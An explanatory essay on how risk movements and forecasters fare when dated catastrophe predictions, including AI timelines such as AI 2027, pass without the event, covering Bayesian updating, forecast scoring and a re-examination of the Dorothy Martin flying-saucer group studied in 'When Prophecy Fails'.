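# What happens to risk movements when predicted catastrophes miss their dates

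## Dated warnings and the ways a date can be missed

A risk movement consists of people and organisations who try to get others to act against a catastrophe they think likely. Religious groups have warned of the end of the world, biologists of famine, physicists of nuclear war, and computer engineers of software failures at the turn of the millennium. More recently, a growing number of researchers have warned about artificial intelligence (AI). Some warnings are dated, meaning they claim that a catastrophe will happen, or probably will, by a stated time. A missed date occurs when that time passes and the predicted event has not happened.

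When a predicted catastrophe misses its date, people mock those who warned of it. They usually infer from the wrong date that the danger was imaginary and that those who warned of it deserve no further hearing. How far that inference holds depends on what the warnings claimed and why nothing happened.

### Predictions, warnings, scenarios and probability forecasts

A prediction, in the strict sense, is a claim that something will happen whatever the audience does. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who said that aliens sent her messages, made one in 1954. As Kelly recounts in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), she predicted an apocalyptic flood that nobody could stop, though her followers could escape it in flying saucers.

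A warning is a conditional prediction that an event will happen unless people act. In December 1960, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow warned an audience of American scientists that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. Speakers often drop the condition for effect, and a listener who never heard it will judge the warning as an unconditional prediction.

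Scenarios commit their writers to less than predictions do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, relies heavily on scenarios. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a definition of a scenario as "a plausible description of how the future might develop", based on consistent assumptions. Its 2014 glossary, reproduced on the Openmod Initiative's wiki, adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

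The best-known scenario about AI does not fit that definition neatly. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrate how superhuman AI might arrive over the following few years, and they call the story "one of many possible futures". But they also give "predictive accuracy" as their goal, and they explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was the year they thought most likely when they published. Under the definition in a World Bank climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction when somebody brands it "most likely". By that rule, the year in the title is a weak prediction, and the detail around it is still scenario. Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work through a future closely even when that future is unlikely. Each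 added detail could turn out to be wrong, so the whole story must be less probable than its date.

A probability forecast covers many years, so the end of any single year cannot refute it. People who work on AI call an estimate of when a stated capability or event will arrive a timeline, and they usually express it as this kind of forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* summarises the views of surveyed AI experts as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. If full automation is still not feasible when 2048 ends, the forecast will not have failed, because the experts gave that outcome an 80% chance.

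### The forms a date can take

A prediction is easiest to check when it names a fixed day. Martin's flood was due on 21 December 1954, and by the next morning everyone involved could tell whether it had come. A prediction that names a period is nearly as easy to check. In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller reported in *Accidental War* that experts thought China would probably test its first atomic weapons between late 1962 and early 1964. They also reported Snow's prediction that 12 countries would be able to manufacture fissionable material by 1965. That prediction is harder to check despite its clear date, because people can argue for years over what counts as being able.

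A deadline of "within ten years" is harder to track, because the period starts on the day of speaking. Snow's ran out at the end of 1970. A speaker who repeats the phrase every year moves the deadline every year, and listeners who did not write down the first one may never notice it pass. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within five years. That puts the deadline around the spring of 2030. Some warnings have no date, so they can never be proved wrong by a deadline passing. In his farewell address of January 1981, President Jimmy Carter said that it might be only a matter of time before madness or miscalculation let nuclear weapons loose.

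Forecasters who think in probabilities often shorten the whole spread to one year, and they have two common ways to pick it. The modal year is the single most likely year. The median year is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can lie years apart, as in this invented forecast from the start of 2025:

| Year | Chance that the event comes in this year | Chance that it has come by the end of this year |
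|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 16% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2030. Treating 2027 as a deadline badly misreads the forecast, because the forecaster gives the event only a 26% chance of happening by then. The median is later than the mode because the event cannot happen earlier than now but could happen very late.

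The *AI 2027* scenario used an earlier date than the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on it. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and because "it would be annoying to change". AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians, which makes the change of view look larger than it was. Forecasts can also move earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

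### Why a date can pass quietly

If the predicted date passes and nothing happens, there may never have been any danger. The mechanism may not have existed, or the forecaster may have misjudged it so badly that no later date would have been right either.

A forecast can also miss its date because a real danger arrives later than predicted. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, some months after the window that Goldstein and Miller had reported from experts. Anyone who decided that summer that China had no bomb programme worth worrying about would have been proved wrong by the autumn.

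The catastrophe may also have been averted because people acted on the warning. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells Nineveh that it will fall in forty days, the people mend their ways, and God spares them. If an intelligence service learned of an attack in time to stop it, the record would likewise show a predicted attack that never happened. It is harder to tell whether repairs to the world's computers in the late 1990s averted a catastrophe, because that requires estimating what unrepaired machines would have done.

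Sometimes a predicted catastrophe did not happen because of luck. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that there has been no unintended nuclear explosion so far, despite a long list of accidents and errors that raised the risk of one. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, splits a nuclear war over Cuba into four steps: something happens that could start a crisis, a crisis follows, the crisis crosses the nuclear threshold, and full-scale war results. The first step happened three times in 50 years, or 6% a year. The yearly risk of war is that 6% multiplied by the chance of going on through each later step, so it is smaller than 6%, and long quiet runs are normal even when the danger is real. At a risk of 1% a year, for instance, ten years pass without a war about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

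The different ways a date can be missed look alike on the day itself. Telling them apart requires evidence about whether the mechanism exists, how far it has progressed, what people did about it, and how close any near misses came. Such evidence can be weighed with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Ten years without nuclear war are certain if there was no danger, and about 90% likely if the danger was 1% a year. The ratio is about 1.1, so those ten years are only weak evidence that there was no danger. If a prophet predicts a flood on a particular Tuesday, however, a dry Tuesday disproves the prophecy, because it would be impossible if the prophecy were true.

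### Missed dates and missed events

The opposite error is a missed event, which happens without anyone having warned of it. Few specialists foresaw the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991, and only a few came close to anticipating the financial crises of 2008. Together the warnings and the outcomes make a two-by-two table:

| | The event happens in the period | The event does not happen in the period |
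|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Correct warning | False alarm (missed date) |
| **Nobody warned** | Missed event | Correct silence |

Here, a "false alarm" is a warning that is not followed by the predicted event within the stated time and place. The term covers catastrophes that were averted or escaped by luck, as well as imaginary dangers, so the table does not show whether a warning was a good one.

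A warner can avoid every missed event by warning all the time, or every false alarm by never warning. The right balance depends on costs. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays to act whenever the probability of the event is above C/L. When the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, and someone who warns at exactly that probability will raise a false alarm nineteen times out of twenty while giving sound advice every time. A flat "it will happen" hides this threshold from listeners, whose own costs may be quite different, whereas a stated probability lets them apply a threshold of their own.

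Three-quarters of US tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson suggest in *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes* that forecasters are more willing to warn in marginal cases because the public forgives a false alarm more readily than a missed tornado.

Their paper also notes that timing errors come in degrees, which the table can't show. It cites a 2007 argument that a warning that misses by two minutes should be judged differently from one that misses by two hours. The 2007 proposal was to replace "right" and "wrong" with a scale (unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned, falsely warned) that covers errors of intensity, place and time. In the tornado data, a strict yes or no hides many near misses. Of 13,593 false alarms from 2000 to 2004, 9,293, or about two-thirds, came on days when at least one tornado touched down in the local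 forecast office's area, so the forecasters had the right day and roughly the right region. The other 4,300 came on days when the office confirmed no tornado anywhere in its area. Some of the false alarms were probably correct warnings, because weak tornadoes in empty country can go unconfirmed.

For a danger that builds over years, the equivalent of two minutes may be several months, as with China's bomb. Forecasters can also estimate the error before the date arrives by comparing the actual pace of events with the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the *AI 2027* group's review of its own scenario, put real AI progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

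### What can change afterwards

Once a date has passed, people ask whether the movement "survived" it. That question runs together several things that need separate measurements.

Psychologists have mostly studied members' beliefs. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and the theory is that it pushes people to change one of the beliefs or explain it away. Expert forecasters also use what are called belief-system defences, which are arguments for keeping a theory after its prediction fails. A common one is "right, but early". Such defences can be true, as this one would have been for the experts on China in the summer of 1964.

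A group's size and money are easier to measure than its members' belief, but they need not change with it. A few members may believe as firmly as ever after most have left, and an organisation with paid staff and a building can outlast the conviction it was founded on. Recruitment is especially easy for researchers to misread, because a group that seeks converts after a failed prediction may be more convinced than before, or may just be short of members.

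A missed date can also reduce outsiders' trust. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in trust or in protective action caused by earlier false alarms. One can fall without the other, since people may distrust a forecaster and still take shelter when warned. Policy also changes on a separate schedule. A law or budget that a warning brought about may stay in place for decades after the public has forgotten the date, or a government may drop it while the movement is still growing.

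### The cases, and what the record leaves out

Most of the historical evidence comes from four sources. The oldest is millenarian groups, which expect a sudden, total transformation of the world, often at a set time. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844, and Martin's circle expected a flood in December 1954.

The second is famine. In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!*, and a year later the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

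Warnings of nuclear war have come in waves since the first years of the hydrogen bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell broadcast one on the BBC on 23 December 1954, two days after the date Martin had predicted for her flood, and Snow gave his ten-year warning in 1960.

The last is Y2K, the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s engineers and governments warned that essential systems could fail on 1 January 2000.

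These cases are not a random sample. They are famous partly because their dates were so bold, and people remember striking failures more readily than forecasts that came partly or quietly true. Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because the National Weather Service records both hits and misses. No similar record exists for predicted catastrophes, and one could never include a correct prediction of the end of the world because nobody would survive to record it. Without such a record, nobody knows what fraction of dated warnings fail.

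The groups themselves pose a similar problem. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that research on failed prophecy suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging from groups that lasted because those that collapsed left fewer traces. So the record probably makes warnings look less reliable and movements look tougher than they are. Although researchers watched Martin's group from the inside, Kelly argues from newly unsealed archives that the central claims of their book are false.

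## How much a missed date should change a belief

A missed date counts against anyone who gave the event a high probability. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, is the standard way to work out how much.

### A forecaster and a sceptic

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by a certain date at 90%, a sceptic puts it at 20%, and a listener who knows nothing else about them finds the two equally credible. In 200 such situations, suppose the forecaster's figure is correct in 100 and the sceptic's in the other 100. The catastrophe would fail to come by the date in 10 of the forecaster's cases and 80 of the sceptic's. The forecaster is therefore right in only 10 of the 90 cases where the date passes without a catastrophe, so the listener's confidence in the forecaster's figure should drop from 50% to about 11%.

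The general rule comes from computing one quantity in two ways. To find the chance that the forecaster is right and the date passes quietly, one can take the chance that the forecaster is right and multiply it by the chance of a miss in that case. Or one can take the overall chance of a miss and multiply it by the chance that the forecaster is right given a miss. The two products are equal, so dividing by the chance of a miss gives Bayes' rule (the vertical bar means "given"):

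P(right | miss) = P(miss | right) × P(right) / P(miss) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The listener starts at 1 to 1 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, to get odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the sceptic.

How much a forecaster loses depends heavily on how bold the forecast was. Here is the forecaster's share after each outcome, still starting level with a sceptic who gives 20%:

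| Forecaster's probability | Share if the event happens | Share if the date passes quietly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 47% |
| 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 11% |
| 99% | 83% | 1% |

A forecaster who goes from 90% to 99% gains almost no credibility if the event happens and loses nearly all of it if it doesn't, so raising a figure for effect is a very bad risk.

The listener's initial confidence in the forecaster matters too. A listener who was 95% sure of the forecaster beforehand had odds of 19 to 1. The miss cuts those odds to 19 to 8, which leaves the listener 70% sure. Two people can therefore see the same miss, reason correctly, and still disagree about whom to trust.

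The 11% is the chance that the forecaster's figure was better than this particular sceptic's, not the chance that the danger is real. The sceptic may also believe in the danger but expect it later. Working out how much a missed date should change belief in the danger itself requires treating whether it exists and when it would strike as separate questions.

### Whether and when

Someone might think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it has the same chance of striking every year and a 50% chance of striking within five years. The yearly chance is then about 13%, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5.

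Suppose someone starts with even odds that a danger is real. Five quiet years are certain if there is no danger and 50% likely if there is, so after five quiet years the odds are 2 to 1 against the danger, and belief in it falls from 50% to 33%. Five more quiet years double the odds again, to 4 to 1, and belief falls to 20%.

| Quiet years so far | Belief that the danger is real | Median further wait, if it is real | Overall chance of the event in the next five years |
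|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 years | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 5 years | 17% |
| 10 | 20% | 5 years | 10% |
| 15 | 11% | 5 years | 6% |

The third column never changes because a danger with a constant yearly chance is as likely to strike after many quiet years as it was at the start, just as a die's chance of showing a six stays the same after a long run without one. So a person can rationally become much less sure that a danger exists while still holding that, if it does exist, it is as likely to strike in the coming year as it ever was.

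The decision about what to do depends on the last column. If five years of protection cost a twentieth of the loss, the threshold is again 5%, and protection is still barely worth buying after 15 quiet years, long after most people would have stopped listening.

At the 1% a year of the earlier nuclear example, five quiet years take belief only from 50% to 49%.

### Hope during a fruitless search

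Some dangers would have to arrive within a certain period or not at all, rather than having a constant yearly chance. Waiting changes their probability in a less intuitive way, which Falk, Lipson and Konold worked out in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search* (1994), a paper on the statistics and psychology of looking for something that may not be there. A hope function shows how the chance of success changes as the search keeps failing.

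Their main illustration is a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. Each drawer is equally likely, so each has a 10% chance of holding the letter. Finding the first four drawers empty rules out 40 of every 100 possibilities. The letter is in the desk in 40 of the remaining 60, so the chance that it is there has fallen from 80% to 67%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, only one is left, and both chances are 33%. If the last drawer is empty too, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to zero.

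If each drawer stands for a year, this example describes a danger that must strike within eight years if it is real. After seven quiet years, the chance that it strikes in the coming year has more than tripled, so a believer who says it must be close now has a point. So does a doubter who says the long wait makes the danger less believable. In the earlier example, where the yearly chance of a real danger striking is constant, the believer would be wrong, because the overall chance of the event in the coming year falls from 6.5% at the start to 4.3% after five quiet years. Whether the believer has a point depends on whether there is some reason, independent of the wait, to think the danger has a deadline.

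Falk and colleagues' subjects had great difficulty finding the correct answers, and some said that the chance of a late bus arriving by midnight did not depend on how much time was left. The researchers asked subjects to state probabilities and did not watch them wait or bet, so people might do better at a real bus stop. Still, if people misjudge the chance that a late bus will come, their intuitions about a predicted catastrophe are probably unreliable too.

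### Why an honest forecaster's date moves back

In the constant-chance example, the median date for a real danger is year 5 at the start, year 10 after five quiet years and year 15 after ten. The date moves because the event can no longer happen in the years that have passed, so their share of the probability shifts to later years or to "never". The forecaster has not changed the theory or made excuses, although to an unfriendly observer this looks like a doomsayer who keeps postponing doomsday.

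A forecaster who expects the date to recede does not necessarily have to move it now. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) states that a probability forecast should be a martingale, which means that today's figure should equal the average of the figures one expects to hold later. In the example, there is a 75% chance that five years pass without the event and belief falls to 33%, and a 25% chance that the event happens and belief rises to 100%. The average is 0.75 × 33% + 0.25 × 100%, which is the 50% that the forecaster started with. A long run of small moves in one direction is therefore normal, because a small chance of a large move the other way balances it.

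The martingale rule does limit how often a confident forecast can reverse. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* argues that a swing from 90% to 10% should be very unlikely, and that a method that regularly produces such swings is faulty. A coherent forecast that stands at 90% has at most a one-in-nine chance of later falling to 10%. A forecaster who was nearly certain of several separate catastrophes and later quietly dropped most of them was overconfident about them, however good the reasons given each time.

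The main difference between a coherent revision and an evasion is that a coherent forecaster becomes less confident in the danger when moving the date back, while an evasive one stays just as confident. In the table above, belief in the danger falls from 50% to 33% and then to 20% as the date moves back. Revisions are also easier to judge if the forecaster published the whole spread of probabilities beforehand, since anyone can then calculate how far the date should have moved and compare.

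A forecaster who is completely certain that the danger is real, and completely certain of its yearly chance, can repeat "90% within five years" after every miss without breaking any rule of probability, because Bayes' rule cannot change a belief held with total certainty. Misses can lower the forecaster's confidence only if the forecaster gives some weight, even a little, to being wrong. For example, the forecaster might allow a 1% chance that the true figure for each five-year period is the sceptic's 20%. Three quiet periods in a row have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 if the forecaster is right and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 if the sceptic is right. After three such periods, the forecaster's confidence should fall from 99% to about 16%.

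### Why the most likely year usually passes quietly

Forecasts of when something new will arrive tend to have a long tail on the late side, and forecasters often describe them with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A median and a spread, written σ (sigma), define the log-normal curve. With a median of 6 years and a σ of 0.8, there is about a 10% chance of waiting less than 2.2 years and about a 10% chance of waiting more than 16.7.

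A log-normal curve peaks at the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where e is about 2.718. Here that is 6 × e^(−0.64), or about 3.2 years, so the most likely moment comes at little more than half the median wait. Only 21% of the probability falls before then. The twelve months around the peak hold only about 11%, though that is more than any other twelve months.

In any log-normal forecast, the probability that the event happens by its most likely date depends only on σ and is always below half. It is 31% when σ is 0.5 and 12% when σ is 1.2. So the less sure forecasters are of the timing, the greater the chance that their most likely year will pass without the event. The year in *AI 2027* was a most likely year in this sense, and AI Futures Project has said that its forecasters were never confident of AGI in 2027.

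When the forecast's most likely date passes without a catastrophe, belief in the danger should barely change. The chance of no catastrophe by then was 79% under the forecast and 100% if there is no danger, so someone who started at 50% belief in the danger should drop to 44%. The median date should move from 6 years after the forecast to about 7.4. Since 3.2 years have already passed, the median wait has shortened from 6 years to about 4.2, if the catastrophe is coming at all. If a forecaster announces this revision, newspapers will probably report it as a postponement.

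### Other evidence, and action

The calculations so far count only the missed date as evidence, but in practice other evidence arrives during the wait. The likelihood ratios for all the evidence, including the missed date, can be multiplied together if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the danger is real and when it is not.

Five quiet years in the constant-chance example count 2 to 1 against the danger. If engineers also find an early stage of the mechanism at work in those years, and this finding is six times as probable when the danger is real, the combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour. Belief then rises from 50% to 75% even though the date has passed. If instead there are no early signs, and three in four real dangers would have shown some by now, the odds become 8 to 1 against and belief falls from 50% to 11%.

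In 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding earlier. Three months without full automation would on their own have pushed the date slightly later, but here also other evidence outweighed the wait. Lifland moved his forecast earlier by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project.

A missed date is weaker evidence against a danger if people responded to the warning with precautions that might have removed it. Suppose a real danger would strike by the date with 90% probability if nobody did anything. A quiet date is then 10 times as likely if there was no danger, so belief in the danger falls from 50% to 9%. Now suppose people take precautions that have an 80% chance of removing the danger. The chance of a quiet date, even if the danger was real, is now 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. A quiet date is then only about 1.2 times as likely if there was no danger, and belief falls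 from 50% to 45%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 80%, which can't be estimated from the quiet date alone. A warner who simply assumes that the precautions worked makes the warning impossible to refute. Somebody has to estimate their effect from other evidence, such as what happened in places that took none, and making that estimate is the hard part of judging Y2K. Without that evidence, the miss doesn't count against either side, and it is no reason to credit the warner.

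### One forecast and many

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely still fail to happen one time in ten, and someone who sees only one such forecast cannot tell bad luck from bad judgement. A single miss can refute a claim of certainty, and it can shift the odds between two rival probabilities for the same event, as it did between the forecaster and the sceptic, but it is weak evidence about how far to trust the forecaster's other probabilities.

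A series of forecasts can provide more evidence than a single missed date, if someone scores them. A common measure is the Brier score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines as the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. For the missed date at the start of this section, the forecaster scores 0.81 and the sceptic 0.04.

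The Brier score rewards people for stating what they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 90% to get attention will average 0.25, a worse score. It also penalizes overconfidence that looks impressive. If one person says 90% on ten questions, another says 99%, and nine of the ten events happen, the bolder person was closer on nine questions but still has the worse score, 0.098 against 0.090, because of the event that didn't happen.

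A longer series of predictions can distinguish overconfidence from poor ranking, which a single miss cannot do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), researchers had an AI language model estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have received for answering 50% every time. Yet when a solved conjecture was paired at random with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, so the ranking was useful even though the estimates were far too high. A risk movement could likewise be much too confident about dates and still have a sound sense of which dangers deserve attention first.

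It takes a long series of predictions to show that one forecaster is better than another, even for presidential elections, which come up more often than predicted catastrophes. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how many elections a skilled forecaster would need to build a visibly better record than a pundit who flips a coin. Even under generous assumptions, such as that the forecaster's skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Telling a forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% takes 2,588 years.

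Splitting one event into many predictions adds less evidence than the number of predictions suggests. An American election yields results in 50 states, but a forecaster who misjudges the national mood will be wrong in many of them at once. Grimmer and colleagues show that the uncertainty from these shared errors stays the same until there is another election, however many states are added. By their formula, if the correlation between errors is 0.5, fifty state results carry about as much information as two independent ones. Ten predictions about the same famine, based on the same theory of population and food, likewise provide far fewer than ten independent tests of the person who made them.

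Many old forecasts can't be included in a series because nobody can say whether they came true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in quite different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

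The nearest thing to a scored record of forecasts about catastrophic risk comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters" with unusually good records on short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Both groups expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, but they were too optimistic about climate technology. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Someone who had seen only the AI results would have concluded that forecasters are too cautious about technology.

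Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned improbable events that did not happen. This is a serious weakness in scoring forecasts of rare catastrophes. If the true risk is 1% a year, a person who says 0% every year has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, and a person who says 1% has 0.0099. Centuries of scores would barely separate them, even though the first person ruled out a catastrophe that is more likely than not to happen within 70 years.

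Short-term accuracy also did not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risks by 2100, so people who expect catastrophe and people who don't have about equally good records so far. This result rests on only 38 questions, and the next group resolves in 2030.

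## What believers and experts do with their beliefs after a miss

Under Bayes' rule, people whose confident prediction fails should become less confident. A well-known claim is that committed believers instead hold a failed prophecy more firmly than before and try harder to convert others. It comes mainly from one book about one small group, the Chicago circle around Dorothy Martin.

### The flood and the book

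Martin, a housewife in the suburb of Oak Park, believed aliens guided her hand as she wrote their messages. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The couple had been Christian missionaries and now ran a discussion group on flying saucers. The believers expected the saucers to arrive on 20 December 1954, the day before the predicted flood.

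Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, found the group through a newspaper story about the prediction. They joined it with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and published their account as *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

The psychologists predicted that believers would keep a refuted belief, and recruit harder for it, under five conditions. The believers had to hold the belief deeply and have done things for it that were hard to undo. The belief had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and events had to refute it in a way the believers could not deny. Each believer also needed the company of others who shared the belief. The psychologists expected believers to recruit because each convert would seem like evidence that the belief was right, which would ease the discomfort of having been wrong.

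According to the book, events matched the theory. The followers removed all metal from their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home". Martin sent them into the backyard several times to meet a saucer, but none came. Early on the 21st she received a message, later known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had turned most reporters away now contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope that the saucers would come late. This change was the psychologists' main evidence that failure had made the group recruit harder. They wrote that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

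The book was about a small case, but its theory was also meant to explain the Millerites, the 17th-century Jews who followed Sabbatai Zevi as the Messiah until he converted to Islam, and by implication the first Christians. A year later Festinger published *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, which became one of the most influential books in psychology.

### Recruiting before the date

The case supports the theory only if the group recruited little before the failure and a great deal after it. Kelly compared the book with the researchers' notes, which were in a sealed box among Festinger's papers, and with the flying-saucer magazines of the time. These sources show that the group had been recruiting for months before the failure.

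In April 1954 Martin wrote down a message from an alien called Elder Brother telling her to look for followers, or "little fishes". Later messages made Charles Laughead responsible for publicity and told Lillian to send copies to every flying-saucer club she could reach. Martin tried to convert high-school students, and local parents' groups complained. The book says that Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August and that apparently none printed his announcement, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a promise of a book of Martin's teachings. A second letter followed in October. In December the university dismissed Laughead for promoting the beliefs too aggressively.

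Kelly also found that the psychologists classified similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and another member spent more than an hour explaining the flood to a man who had come to the house to sell cemetery plots. The book treats this as an oddity from a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured a visiting Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book presents as a good illustration of the group's recruiting methods.

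### Brother Henry

Riecken participated in the group as well as observing it. Martin introduced him to the others as Brother Henry, a title she had given nobody else at that meeting, and later told him he was a favourite son of God. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any kind of message.

The notes describe the night of the failure in detail. Martin first offered an explanation that satisfied nobody. Riecken mocked it and then walked out of the house, and Charles Laughead followed him. Inside, Martin wept, begged the group to stay together and warned that dark forces were attacking it. Outside, Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech, saying he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and announced that his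 doubts had gone. Festinger recorded that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the Christmas message.

Two of the book's most important pieces of evidence, Laughead's declaration of faith and the message that rescued the prophecy, came straight after a researcher had asked for reassurance and then rewarded it. Laughead's speech still vividly describes a man trapped by his sacrifices, but he gave it to encourage a doubter he thought important, and nobody can tell what he would have said if left alone.

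The other observers influenced the group too. Elizabeth Williams, a paid observer in Michigan, introduced herself by describing an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later faked automatic writing for a member she disliked. The researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, an article on Kelly's findings. Because so many members were only pretending to believe, it is hard to use the group to test a theory about the support believers give one another.

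### After the date

On Christmas Day a new observer, Marsh Ray, reported that the group had no leadership and that he saw no recruiting. Two days later its members had to leave Martin's house because they expected the police. Some hid in another suburb, where a young follower told Ray that the younger people felt let down. Martin soon left the Midwest, and the group broke up.

In 1955 Martin told the editor of the *Saucerian*, another flying-saucer magazine, that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead told the same editor that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Within two years Martin was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. In February 1955 Lillian Laughead published an article about alien footprints that mentioned neither the flood nor the Christmas message. Kelly also checked the 24 volumes of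 teachings that Martin's later followers compiled and found that none defends or describes the prediction.

*When Prophecy Fails* blames the collapse on outside pressure. Martin was threatened with commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting a claim that they were insane and should lose their children. The psychologists suggested that the movement might have grown without these troubles. The troubles were real, so the case cannot show how long belief would have lasted without them. But they weaken the psychologists' conclusion as much as Kelly's, because a group that collapsed under outside pressure is not evidence that such groups endure.

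Festinger's two accounts also disagree about how committed the group was. The 1956 book counts 33 people at the Michigan meetings, of whom only eight were heavily committed and 18 could hardly be called members. His 1957 book describes a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

### What survives of the story

Poulomi Saha, who studies cults at the University of California, Berkeley, has accused Kelly of reading the evidence selectively. Parts of Kelly's case are open to that charge, partly because of their dates. The saucers had already missed one promised pick-up before 18 December, and the psychologists counted recruiting after that miss as a response to failure. Some of Kelly's most striking quotations come from the days that followed, including a note by Riecken on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". Such notes fit the psychologists'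 theory about as well as they fit Kelly's. The instructions from April and the magazine letters do not have this problem because they came months earlier.

Kelly also says Riecken admitted that he "precipitated" the climax of the study. In the notes, Riecken used that word for the scene inside the house after he walked out. That is a narrower admission, though the order of events supports Kelly's broader reading. Much of the evidence about later belief is inferred from what people did not say. Martin may have stopped mentioning the flood because she no longer believed in it, or because it embarrassed her.

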